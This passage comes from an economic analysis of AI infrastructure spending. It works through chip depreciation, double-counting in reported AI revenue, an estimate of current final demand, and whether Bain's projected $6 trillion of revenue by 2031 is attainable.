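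Lee and Greenbaum describe a widening gap between when companies commit money and when the computing comes online. If $1.5 trillion of equipment earns nothing in its first year and still becomes obsolete after five, it has to return about $521 billion in each of the remaining four years. That is nearly a third more than the $396 billion a year needed without the delay. A one-year delay therefore raises the required annual return much more than a slightly higher interest rate would.

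### How long AI chips last

Lee and Greenbaum call the useful life of chips the most influential variable in the total cost of the buildout. The table shows the calculation for different useful lives, still assuming a 10% return and that all equipment wears out at the same rate. In the second column, spending stays at $1.5 trillion a year. In the last two columns, the equipment in service stays at $7.5 trillion, which is what $1.5 trillion a year buys over five years.

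| Useful life | Yearly return needed if spending stays at $1.5 trillion | Spending needed to keep $7.5 trillion of equipment in service | Yearly return needed on that equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | $1.73 trillion | $3.75 trillion | $4.32 trillion |
| 3 years | $1.81 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $3.02 trillion |
| 4 years | $1.89 trillion | $1.88 trillion | $2.37 trillion |
| 5 years | $1.98 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1.98 trillion |
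| 6 years | $2.07 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $1.72 trillion |
| 7 years | $2.16 trillion | $1.07 trillion | $1.54 trillion |

In the second column, a shorter equipment life slightly reduces the revenue the industry must earn, because there is less equipment to finance. With a three-year life, spending $1.5 trillion a year keeps only $4.5 trillion of equipment in service. The industry needs nearly as much revenue as it would with the longer life but has 40% less computing to sell, so it must earn about 50% more per chip.

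The last column better shows how much the assumed life matters for a given amount of computing. Recovering the investment would take half of $6 trillion in revenue with a three-year life, a third with five years, and about a quarter with seven. With a two-year life it would take 72%, and the rest seems unlikely to cover the industry's running costs.

Estimates of how long chips last vary about as widely as the figures in the table. Lee and Greenbaum say the usual assumption is four to six years. KPMG says chips "typically amortize in 18‑24 months", and some cards with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, in 12 months.

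The main argument that AI chips have short useful lives is that Nvidia now releases a new generation every year, and each does far more work per dollar than the last. Lee and Greenbaum report that many analysts therefore doubt the four-to-six-year depreciation schedules in companies' accounts. In their example, the owner of a $50,000 chip depreciates it by $10,000 a year for five years. If a much better chip makes it uneconomic after three years, the owner still has $20,000 of its cost on the books.

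Lee and Greenbaum note, however, that companies still pay enough to rent older Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. The A100 came out in 2020, so this estimate reflects actual use, not just forecasts. Older chips can do less demanding work, such as answering simple queries or generating training data, while newer ones train the leading models.

The rental evidence seems to rule out KPMG's figure as a typical working life, because nobody would pay much for a six-year-old chip if chips were usually worthless after two years. KPMG gives no basis for its figure, which may be how long owners hope to take to recover the purchase price. In that case the two claims are compatible, and a chip that pays for itself in two years and works for five is an excellent investment.

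But rental prices may reflect the current shortage more than the value of the chips. Lee and Greenbaum themselves raise the possibility that AI developers are so short of computing that they will rent almost anything. If Bain's $1.5 trillion a year is spent, the shortage should ease, and old chips would lose value first. Owners would then face falling prices and shorter chip lives at the same time. A shortage of electricity, unlike a shortage of chips, can make it profitable to scrap a chip that still works, because a new one could use the same power more productively.

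Five years is therefore a fair central assumption for 2026, though probably slightly generous for an industry with plenty of chips. The accounting treatment doesn't settle the matter, because a company that lengthens depreciation from four years to six reports higher profits for a while but has spent the same cash and will need new chips on the same date.

### Bain's calculation a year earlier

The repayment method also roughly supports Bain's 2025 estimate that $500 billion of yearly capex would require $2 trillion of revenue. Five years of spending at $500 billion a year must return about $660 billion a year, which is again 33% of the required revenue. Bain said companies would need the $2 trillion to "profitably meet demand" for computing in 2030.

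The $800 billion gap in that edition is what remained after Bain counted the money that AI's customers could free up. Crawford, Hoecker and Aulanier (2025), in *Technology Report 2025*, give the breakdown:

| Source of money | Amount a year |
| --- | --- |
| Moving all in-house computing to the cloud | $430 billion |
| Saving 20% on sales, marketing and customer support | $510 billion |
| Saving 20% on research and development | $270 billion |
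| Remaining gap | about $800 billion |

The first three lines add up to $1.21 trillion, which leaves about $790 billion of the $2 trillion. These estimates are generous because they assume customers would pay all their savings to AI suppliers, which would leave them no better off for having adopted AI. If customers kept half of the savings, the gap would be about $1.2 trillion. Companies also already spend the $430 billion on ordinary computing, and cloud providers would need to buy ordinary servers to do that work, so little of it would help pay for AI chips.

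In the chapter, Bain describes companies reinvesting their savings "into capital spending on new data centers", but then compares the total with required revenue. If customers put $1.21 trillion a year into building data centers, they would cover the $500 billion of capex more than twice over, and there would be no gap. The calculation works only if the savings go to AI suppliers as payment for services. The press release attributes the savings to companies in the United States, but the figures are almost certainly worldwide, because a 20% saving worth $270 billion implies $1.35 trillion of research spending, close to twice what American businesses spend.

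Required revenue tripled along with spending between the two editions. Bain would have had to raise the ratio of spending to revenue from 25% to 75% to keep required revenue at $2 trillion.

Bain chose to keep its benchmark ratio fixed even though the hyperscalers' own ratio was changing quickly. When the 2025 edition came out, their latest full-year figure was 15%, well below the benchmark. A year later they were heading for about 39%, well above it. With those ratios, required revenue would have risen by only a fifth, from about $3.2 trillion to $3.8 trillion. That smaller increase would have been misleading, because the calculation would have treated the companies' growing strain as normal.

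## What counts as AI revenue, and how much there is now

Bain applies its 25% rule to 2031. Under the same rule, the five hyperscalers' $780 billion of capex in 2026 would require about $3.1 trillion of revenue. AI companies earn far less than that. Calculating the shortfall takes care, because companies and newspapers use "AI revenue" for several different amounts, and adding them often counts the same money more than once.

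### One payment, several companies' revenue

AI often reaches business customers through a chain of suppliers. Suppose a law firm pays $100 a month for an AI research tool. The tool's maker pays $50 of this to a model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose model writes the answers. The developer pays a cloud company $25 for computing, and the cloud company spends $10 on chips.

| Company | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
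| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toolmaker | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Model developer | $50 | $25 | $25 |
| Cloud company | $25 | $10 | $15 |
| Chip maker | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Total | $185 | $85 | $100 |

All four companies can truthfully report the money they receive as AI revenue, for a total of $185, although the law firm paid only $100. That $100 is final demand, the amount end customers pay for AI, counted once.

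Final demand is the right figure to compare with capex because the law firm's $100 has to cover every cost further down the chain, including the chips. In this example, capex is 10% of final demand but only about 5% of the four companies' combined receipts, so double counting makes the chips look almost twice as affordable as they are. Adding another middleman would raise the combined receipts without adding any money to pay for chips.

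Cloud companies' AI revenue can include money from AI developers' shareholders as well as their customers. A developer that receives $50 from customers can spend $80 on computing if its shareholders supply the difference. The cloud company then reports $80 of revenue, $30 of which lasts only as long as the shareholders keep paying. OpenAI may be in roughly this position. *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), from the German technology site dasTECHNO, says OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion between July and September 2026. OpenAI's own revenue that quarter was also $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If both figures are right, OpenAI paid one supplier as much as it earned from all its customers.

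Companies also differ in how they record sales made through a partner. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, describes a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. In September, Axios and other outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion, a figure restated for investors using Anthropic's method. Under OpenAI's own method, it was $50 billion.

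Anthropic's method measures final demand better because it starts from what the customer paid. But investors who tried to convert OpenAI's figure to that basis concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately, according to 华尔街见闻's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Bloomberg.

### Run rates, contracts and savings

Run-rate revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). An extra $1 billion in usage fees over those 28 days adds $13 billion to the run rate. Anthropic cautions that the figure is not a forecast, can swing with holidays, and may include fees from customers later found to have broken its usage policies.

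A fast-growing company's run rate is far higher than its revenue in any year so far. Anthropic's run rate passed $9 billion around the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion. 华尔街见闻 reports that OpenAI expected about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, half the run rate it hoped to reach by December. A run rate is still a better guide to current sales than annual revenue, as long as readers don't mistake it for money already earned.

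The totals for signed contracts are even larger. Microsoft has $677 billion of commercial contracts that it has yet to fulfil, up 73% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a backlog of $578 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the company's October call with investors. These contracts run for years and become revenue only as the companies deliver the service.

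Some of the contracts are also with AI developers, which will have to earn or raise the money to pay for them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic expects to incur about half of its total commitments by the end of 2030, which averages more than $100 billion a year and exceeds what its customers currently pay it. Adding suppliers' backlogs to developers' expected sales would therefore double-count money that no one has paid yet.

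Gains on investments aren't revenue either. Amazon's profit for the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly on its stake in Anthropic. The gain on Anthropic reflects what investors think the company is worth, not sales to customers.

People also often substitute customers' savings for AI revenue. If an insurer pays $200,000 for AI software that saves it $1 million in claims handling, AI revenue is $200,000. The savings limit what the insurer would be willing to pay, but competition between suppliers usually lets customers keep much of the savings.

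Free use brings in no revenue from users. A student who gets help with an essay from a free chatbot may value it highly, and answering the questions uses the developer's computing time, but the student's benefit doesn't help pay for the data center. If the developer shows the student an advertisement, the advertiser's payment counts as revenue.

### AI inside an existing business

Advertising is harder to classify. Meta and Google use AI to decide which ads people see, and advertisers buy more because the ads work better. The extra revenue can pay for chips, but it would be missing from any list of AI sales because the advertisers are buying ads.

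In principle, AI revenue here is the amount AI adds to sales. If a company sells $200 billion of ads with its newest models and would have sold $190 billion with its old ones, the new models have added $10 billion. The company can estimate the effect of a single improvement by trying it on some users and not on others. Estimating the combined effect of several years of improvements is much harder, because nobody knows what the company would have sold if it had stopped developing its software in, say, 2023.

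AI revenue should be measured against what the older software would bring in, rather than against having no AI at all, because advertising systems relied on machine learning long before the current boom. The revenue from those older systems can't justify the capital spending of 2026.

Part of the gain may also come from rivals, since an advertiser who spends more with Meta may spend less with Google or on television. The extra sales help pay for Meta's data centers, but they may overstate how much the industry as a whole has gained. AI can also protect revenue without raising it. If AI answers in Google's search engine keep people from leaving for chatbots, Google's sales may look flat even though the investment has paid off.

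Google and Meta together sell roughly $500 billion of advertising a year. If recent AI has raised that by 5% to 10%, a guess meant only to give a sense of scale, it accounts for $25 billion to $50 billion. That is a substantial amount compared with what AI developers earn, but a tiny fraction of $3.1 trillion.

### What the companies report

| Company | Amount | Period or date in 2026 | What it covers |
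| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion revenue | July to September | All sales, including the full price of sales through cloud partners |
| Anthropic | $81 billion run rate | 31 October | Recent usage and subscription fees, scaled up to a year |
| OpenAI | $10 billion revenue | July to September | Its own sales and its share of certain partner sales |
| OpenAI | $50 billion run rate | End of November | The same, scaled up to a year |
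| Microsoft | $33.2 billion revenue | July to September | All of Azure, its cloud platform |
| Amazon | $46.0 billion revenue | July to September | All of AWS |
| Google | About $31 billion revenue | July to September | All of Google Cloud |

Anthropic's figures are the best documented, because it had to disclose its accounts to sell shares to the public. Rijo, citing its filing, reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue then reached $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone and $11.6 billion in the second. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, an increase The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

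Anthropic's growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. It returned to an operating loss at the same time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But more than 11,900 customers now pay it $100,000 or more, up from just over 950 a year earlier.

OpenAI's figures are less solid because they come from what the company tells investors, as reported in the press. The Information reports that third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% from the quarter before, to $10 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives the same figure, citing The Wall Street Journal. Growth then seems to have stalled. Annualized revenue at the end of November was the same as two months earlier, and revenue for the quarter was running almost 20% below OpenAI's projections, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue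 Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The cloud companies' headline figures cover their entire cloud businesses, which run websites, databases and payroll systems as well as AI. Azure's revenue rose 48% in a year. AWS's rose 39%, its fastest growth in nearly five years, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Amazon's statement, summarized in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), gives a run rate of $184 billion for everything AWS sells. Google Cloud's revenue grew fastest, by 103%. The $31 billion in the table comes from applying that rate to the $15.2 billion that Google reported for the same quarter of 2025.

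In October, these companies mostly gave growth rates for AI itself. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the number of customers using pay-as-you-go credits for Copilot, the company's AI assistant, had grown more than 75% in a quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Amazon said the 500 largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, its service for using AI models from several developers. Amazon calls Bedrock a multibillion-dollar business, which could mean $3 billion or $30 billion. Bedrock's sales also include Anthropic's models, and Anthropic already counts those sales in full in its own revenue.

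### An estimate of final demand

The five companies' combined third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $550 billion a year. This is far too high an estimate of AI revenue, because it includes ordinary cloud computing and counts the developers' computing bills twice, once when customers pay the developer and again when the developer pays the cloud company.

A better estimate takes the two developers' revenue and adds only what cloud companies earn from selling AI to everyone else. The cloud companies don't report that amount separately, so the table uses the growth in their sales over the past year as a stand-in.

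| Step | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's run rate | $81 billion |
| OpenAI's run rate | + $50 billion |
| Partner sales that OpenAI's run rate omits | + $20 billion |
| A year's growth in Azure, AWS and Google Cloud sales | + $157 billion |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | − $40 billion |
| Anthropic's computing costs | − $33 billion |
| OpenAI partner sales that Azure also records | − $20 billion |
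| Estimated final demand | $215 billion |

The three deductions remove $93 billion of double counting. The figure for OpenAI's payments is dasTECHNO's estimate of $10 billion for the quarter, multiplied by four. For Anthropic, the table assumes that computing and infrastructure still cost 48% of revenue, as they did in the second quarter. The last deduction is the least certain, because Microsoft may record more than $20 billion a year from selling OpenAI's models. Amazon and Google probably also record some revenue from selling Anthropic's models, and that should be deducted too.

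The stand-in for cloud sales has errors in both directions. Ordinary cloud computing would have grown somewhat without AI, so part of the $157 billion doesn't belong in the estimate. But counting only the growth leaves out the AI sales that cloud companies were already making a year ago. The estimate also subtracts too much, because it deducts all of the developers' current payments from a year's growth, although some of those payments were already part of cloud revenue a year earlier.

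The estimate also omits a good deal of AI that people buy elsewhere, including the Copilot features in Microsoft's office software, Google's Gemini subscriptions, and the products of Chinese developers and smaller cloud companies. It leaves out the toolmakers' share too. In the law firm example, it would count the $50 that reaches the developer but not the $50 the toolmaker keeps.

These omissions probably outweigh the overcounting, so $250 billion a year seems a fair central estimate for autumn 2026. Anything from $200 billion to $350 billion would be defensible, especially if the higher figure includes some of the gain from better advertising.

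Growth is easiest to measure for the two developers. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published in Epoch AI's newsletter, found that the developers' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. The latest figures, which also follow each company's own method, add up to $131 billion, more than four times the level at the start of the year.

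Most of this growth came early in the year. Up to August, the combined run rate grew by about 65% every three months. Over roughly the next three months it grew by 25%, a pace that would still more than double sales in a year. Accounting revenue lags behind the run rate, and its growth slowed later. The two companies' combined revenue was nearly 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second.

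A few months are not enough to establish a trend. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, from about $71 billion, while OpenAI's stayed flat. Anthropic has told investors to expect slower run-rate growth, possibly much slower. Total final demand has probably grown more slowly than the developers' sales, because it also includes AI features in older software, which started from a larger base.

### The gap in 2026

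At $250 billion a year, final demand covers about 8% of the $3.1 trillion that Bain's rule requires, which leaves a gap of nearly $2.9 trillion. Using $200 billion or $350 billion changes the gap by at most about $100 billion. Even counting all of Google's and Meta's advertising revenue as AI revenue would leave a gap of about $2.4 trillion. The accounting disputes matter a lot for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, but they hardly affect the overall gap.

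The comparison slightly overstates AI revenue relative to spending, because it sets an autumn run rate against capex for all of 2026. Anthropic took in $33 billion of revenue in the first nine months and would add about $20 billion in the last three at its October pace. OpenAI expected $35 billion for the year, which would bring the two developers' combined 2026 revenue to about $88 billion, two thirds of their current run rate. If the rest of the market grew in the same way, final demand for all of 2026 would be closer to $170 billion, or 5% of the requirement.

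In another respect the rule is strict for 2026, because the hyperscalers' existing businesses can support some of the $780 billion. But if worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is already around $1 trillion, the revenue required under the rule is $4 trillion.

Timing matters more, because much of the equipment that companies buy in 2026 will not start earning until 2027. It therefore makes sense to compare current sales with the previous year's capex. The five hyperscalers spent about $380 billion in 2025, for which the rule would require about $1.5 trillion in revenue. Final demand of $250 billion is a sixth of that. Allowing for the delay halves the requirement but still leaves a gap of well over $1 trillion.

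Bain projects that existing uses will cover 20% to 30% of required revenue by 2031, compared with about 8% now. The $4.2 trillion gap for that year is therefore what would remain after sales of today's kinds of AI product grow to about seven times their 2026 level.

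## Whether existing uses can bring in $1.2 to $1.8 trillion by 2031

Bain expects most of the revenue from existing uses to come from businesses. Dina gives the breakdown for 2031:

| Customers | Revenue a year | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consumers | $200 billion to $400 billion | Subscriptions and advertising |
| Businesses | $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion | AI for software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT |

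The business figure is what AI providers would collect, not what their customers would save. Talking Points Memo's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue's Gonna Come From* cites a Gartner forecast that the world will spend just under $6.4 trillion on all information technology in 2026. Existing uses of AI would come to between 19% and 28% of that. The article mocks much of Bain's list of new markets but "cheekily" calls this part of the total real. AI providers don't yet collect most of this revenue, although the products already exist.

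### The growth it would take

Customers now pay roughly $250 billion a year for AI, with a plausible range of $200 billion to $350 billion. The table shows how fast that spending has to grow between autumn 2026 and the middle of 2031.

| AI revenue in autumn 2026 | Growth needed to reach $1.2 trillion | Growth needed to reach $1.8 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $200 billion | 47% a year | 60% a year |
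| $250 billion | 40% a year | 53% a year |
| $350 billion | 30% a year | 42% a year |

From $250 billion, revenue would have to grow 9% to 11% a quarter to reach Bain's range. The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew 25% in roughly the three months to November, which was slow by their standards. If the whole market were growing at that pace, its growth rate could fall by more than half and still be high enough to reach the range.

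Growth will not stay at one rate, though. If AI revenue doubles over the next year and the growth rate then halves every year, to 50%, 25% and so on, revenue in 2031 would be about $1.1 trillion, just below Bain's range. If the growth rate instead fell by a third every year, revenue would be close to $1.8 trillion. A modest difference in how quickly growth slows can therefore move the 2031 figure across Bain's entire range, and a few quarters of data aren't enough to tell which pattern is right.

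The total depends even more on growth in the first year. If revenue grows 60% over the next year instead of doubling, the same two patterns lead to about $660 billion and $900 billion by 2031, both well short of $1.2 trillion. Sales in 2027 will therefore be a good early test of Bain's estimate.

### What consumers would have to pay

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Divided among that many people, Bain's consumer figure is $14 to $28 each per month. Every user would have to buy a standard $20 monthly subscription to bring in about that much, but most use the free version.

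More people will use AI by 2031, and with 3 billion regular users the figure falls to between $67 and $133 a year. For comparison, Meta took in about $200 billion in 2025, or a little under $60 for each of its roughly 3.5 billion daily users. Nearly all of that revenue came from advertising to people who pay nothing.

If a tenth of the 3 billion users paid $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in $72 billion a year. Reaching $200 billion, the bottom of Bain's consumer range, would take another $43 per user from advertising, about three quarters of what Meta earns per user. Reaching $400 billion, the top of the range, would take $109 per user, nearly twice what Meta earns. The bottom of the range therefore looks attainable, but the top would require either a much larger share of paying users or a better advertising business than any that exists today.

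Bain also lists a new market, separate from consumer AI, for chatbots that carry ads and replace web search. The boundary between the two is unclear, since an ad beside a chatbot's advice on buying a washing machine could belong to either. If Bain counts such ads as search, more of the consumer figure has to come from subscriptions.

### What businesses would have to pay

The business figure can be checked against Bain's 2025 savings estimates. Bain thought AI could save 20% of spending on sales, marketing, customer support, and research and development, or $780 billion, which implies total budgets of about $3.9 trillion. AI revenue of $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion from businesses would be 26% to 36% of those budgets, or somewhat less if IT budgets are included.

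Even if customers paid all of those savings to their AI suppliers, the total would be below the low end of Bain's new range for business revenue. Bain must now expect AI to save more than 20%, to raise customers' sales, or to spread to budgets that the earlier estimate left out. In the introduction to the 2026 report, Bain says that operating spending "is migrating from headcount to token spend", which suggests larger savings on staff. The share of payroll that companies could redirect to AI depends on whether AI can do whole jobs.

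The total looks more achievable when divided among office workers. If there are roughly a billion of them worldwide, Bain's range comes to $1,000 to $1,400 per worker per year, or around $80 to $120 a month. That is several times the price of an ordinary chatbot subscription, but some companies already spend far more. *AI Earnings Impact Stalls at 37% Despite $2.59T Spend* (Blake, 2026) reports that Microsoft was on course to spend more than $1 billion a year on its employees' use of Claude, Anthropic's model. Microsoft has about 220,000 employees, so that is over $4,000 each.

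Microsoft then cut the projected bill by more than a third and directed employees to GitHub Copilot. The cut could mean that even a rich technology company finds such bills too high, though Microsoft had another reason to switch because it owns Copilot.

### How widely businesses use AI

Census Bureau survey results suggest that most American businesses have yet to start using AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that 25.0% of US business establishments use it, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The overall share is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

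The 28.2% figure is almost certainly the total share that expects to be using AI within six months, because the corresponding prediction six months earlier was 22.7%. Lichtenberg treats it as an addition to current users, writing that "another 28.2%" expect to use AI by then, which would bring the total to more than half.

The Census figure counts a barber's shop and a bank's head office as one establishment each, so it is a poor guide to spending. According to a Census research paper described in The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, but the share was 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

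Other measures are higher still, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several. Ramp, a business payments company, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly use AI in at least one part of the business. A company where one employee uses a chatbot once a week to write marketing copy could count toward McKinsey's figure while spending little on AI.

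New customers alone are unlikely to produce the growth Bain expects. Even if every American establishment adopted AI, the number of users would rise only fourfold, and many of the new ones would be small. Revenue would have to rise nearly fivefold to reach $1.2 trillion and about sevenfold to reach $1.8 trillion. Most of the increase will have to come from existing customers spending more, particularly large ones.

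Large companies seem to be moving in that direction. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of McKinsey's respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. That is up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%.

### What businesses get for the money

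In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37% of organizations reported any positive effect of AI on operating profit, about the same as the 39% reported the year before (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). McKinsey ran the survey online from 4 May to 8 June and received 1,719 responses from 97 nations, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. McKinsey weighted the responses by each country's share of the world economy.

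Individual workers are much more enthusiastic. ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains* quotes Tinkoff, a senior partner at McKinsey, saying that 80% of respondents believe AI has made them more productive. Both results are people's impressions rather than figures from company accounts, and a marketing manager may know little about how AI has affected the firm's profit.

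The 37% is weaker evidence against Bain than it appears, because operating profit is measured after a company pays for its AI. If a company saves $10 million on customer service by using software that costs $10 million, its profit doesn't change, but the software supplier gains $10 million in revenue. Competition can also force companies to pass their gains on to customers as lower prices.

The flat result suggests that many companies have little surplus from AI to put toward larger bills. According to TechRadar's *Well it's about time*, 20% of organizations say operating costs have constrained their use of AI, though they still plan to invest more. Companies can spend on AI for a few years before seeing results, particularly when they fear falling behind competitors. But they would find it much harder to justify five times today's spending in 2031 if most still saw no effect on profit.

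Savings on staff have also fallen short of expectations. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* compares two of the firm's annual surveys. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount over the following year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had. The share expecting a reduction over the next year nevertheless rose to 39% in the 2026 survey.

AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that MIT Sloan summarized in September 2026. Downloads did not rise to match.

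AI suppliers benefit from that extra activity in the short run, since many charge by the token. But their customers earn money from finished software that people want. If reviewing, testing and deciding what to build remain slow, companies will eventually question why they are paying for so much code.

AI coding may also take revenue from other software. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying one or more software products or features because they could build them in-house. The model developer then gains revenue at the software company's expense. If the product they decided against was itself an AI tool, total AI revenue could fall, because the tokens used to build a tool may cost less than a subscription.

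### Signs that the estimate is too low

Surveys of customers have so far been a poor guide to suppliers' sales. The share of companies reporting higher profits from AI stayed flat while the two leading developers' combined run rate more than quadrupled. Cloud computing growth also sped up, although growth usually slows in businesses this large. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) gives annual growth of 63% for Google Cloud and 28% for Amazon's AWS in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, those rates had reached 103% and 39%. Part of this demand, however, comes from AI developers spending their investors' money.

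Suppliers might have sold even more with more computing capacity. High rents for old chips and the sharp rise in memory prices suggest a shortage. If so, customers would buy more at today's prices than they can now, and new data centers would add sales soon after they opened.

Yet the computing shortage can't be the only constraint. Bain found that leading AI developers are investing up to $9.75 billion in "forward-deployed engineering", or placing their own engineers with customers to help them use AI, Webindia123 reports. Developers would have little reason to spend that much if customers who could use AI without help were already waiting for capacity. Probably the shortage holds back sales to heavy users such as software companies, and slow adoption holds back sales to everyone else.

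Some revenue forecasts have turned out far too low. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Anthropic was aiming for annualized revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. Two months before that deadline, its annualized revenue was already three times the top of that range. OpenAI, by contrast, was running almost 20% below its own revenue projections for the final quarter of 2026. Anthropic beat its target by far more than OpenAI missed, but two companies competing for the same customers are not a reliable guide to the market as a whole.

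Bain has also forecast too low in the past. Bain & Company's *Market for AI products and services could reach up to $990 billion* (2024) forecast a market of $780 billion to $990 billion by 2027, growing 40% to 55% a year. Existing uses would need to grow at almost the same rate to reach Bain's 2031 range, so the earlier forecast looks like an encouraging precedent.

Bain's 2024 forecast for 2027 included AI hardware as well as software. The world will probably spend around $1 trillion on AI infrastructure alone in 2026, which is already more than the top of Bain's range for hardware and software together. Customers are paying only about $250 billion a year for AI. Bain underestimated how much companies would spend on chips and servers, but that doesn't show that it is now underestimating how much customers will pay for AI.

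### Falling prices

The price of a given amount of AI work tends to fall as chips and models improve, so AI companies have to sell more work each year to keep revenue steady. If the price halves, for example, use has to double to keep revenue the same and triple to raise it by half. The table shows how much use would have to grow each year for revenue to rise from $250 billion to Bain's range, at different rates of price decline.

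| Yearly fall in price | Yearly growth in use to reach $1.2 trillion | Yearly growth in use to reach $1.8 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 80% | 7 times | 7.6 times |
| 90% | 14 times | 15 times |

Even if the price of AI fell by only 50% a year, it would be about one twenty-fifth of today's by the middle of 2031. Customers would then have to use roughly 120 to 180 times as much AI for revenue to reach $1.2 to $1.8 trillion.

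The price elasticity of demand measures how much use changes when the price changes. When it is above 1, a small price cut raises use by a larger percentage than it lowers the price, so revenue grows. If prices halve every year, an elasticity of about 1.5 would be enough to increase revenue by 40% a year, even if nothing else raised demand. Use also grows because models improve and new customers arrive, so a lower elasticity could be enough.

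The effect of falling prices on revenue will vary widely among the uses in Bain's estimate. A company that receives a million customer calls a year and pays $1 to have AI handle each one spends $1 million. If the price falls to 10 cents, the bill drops to $100,000, because customers won't call ten times as often. The company might use AI to give callers longer and better answers, but that probably wouldn't bring the bill back to $1 million. Falling prices are likely to reduce revenue from a use like this once most companies have adopted it.

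Software development has more room to grow. When AI work becomes cheaper, a programmer can have an agent test a dozen solutions or fix old problems that weren't worth the cost before. Blake reports that Gartner expects the computing cost of each agent task to rise more than fivefold through 2028 because tasks will become more complex. If the price per token fell by three quarters over that period, an agent would have to use more than 20 times as many tokens per task for Gartner to be right. The gap between coding activity and software releases suggests that customers may not find all of that extra work worth buying.

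Consumer revenue is better protected from the falling cost of tokens. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, and when costs fall, the developer can offer a better model or higher limits at the same price. Advertisers pay for people's attention, so ad revenue doesn't depend on the cost of tokens either. The greater danger to subscription revenue is that free products become good enough for almost everyone.

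Developers' revenue has risen so much that use must have grown far faster than any fall in prices. That makes $1.2 trillion by 2031 attainable, perhaps slightly more likely than not. $1.8 trillion looks much less likely, because revenue would have to keep growing by more than 50% a year until 2031. The heaviest users have already adopted AI, and cheaper models are competing for the simpler work.

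## Where the remaining $4.2 trillion might come from

Bain fills the gap between existing uses and $6 trillion with four new markets. 金融界 has the fullest account of them, including a figure for new products that Dina leaves out. The table's last column gives the size of a related market today.

| New market | Bain's yearly figure for 2031 | Bain's assumption | Related market today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
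| Search and advertising | $100 billion to $200 billion or more | Chatbots carry ads and replace most web search | Google's search ads, about $225 billion in 2025 |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $400 billion | Machines break down less and cost less to run | Industrial automation, about $320 billion |
| Simulations, digital twins and robots | $900 billion | Research and manufacturing costs fall by 10% | Industrial robots, about $17 billion a year |
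| Products that do not exist yet | About $3 trillion | They fill the rest of the gap | Medicines, about $1.7 trillion a year |

The top three lines add up to $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. That leaves at least $2.7 trillion to find if existing uses bring in $1.8 trillion, and as much as $3.4 trillion if they bring in only $1.2 trillion.

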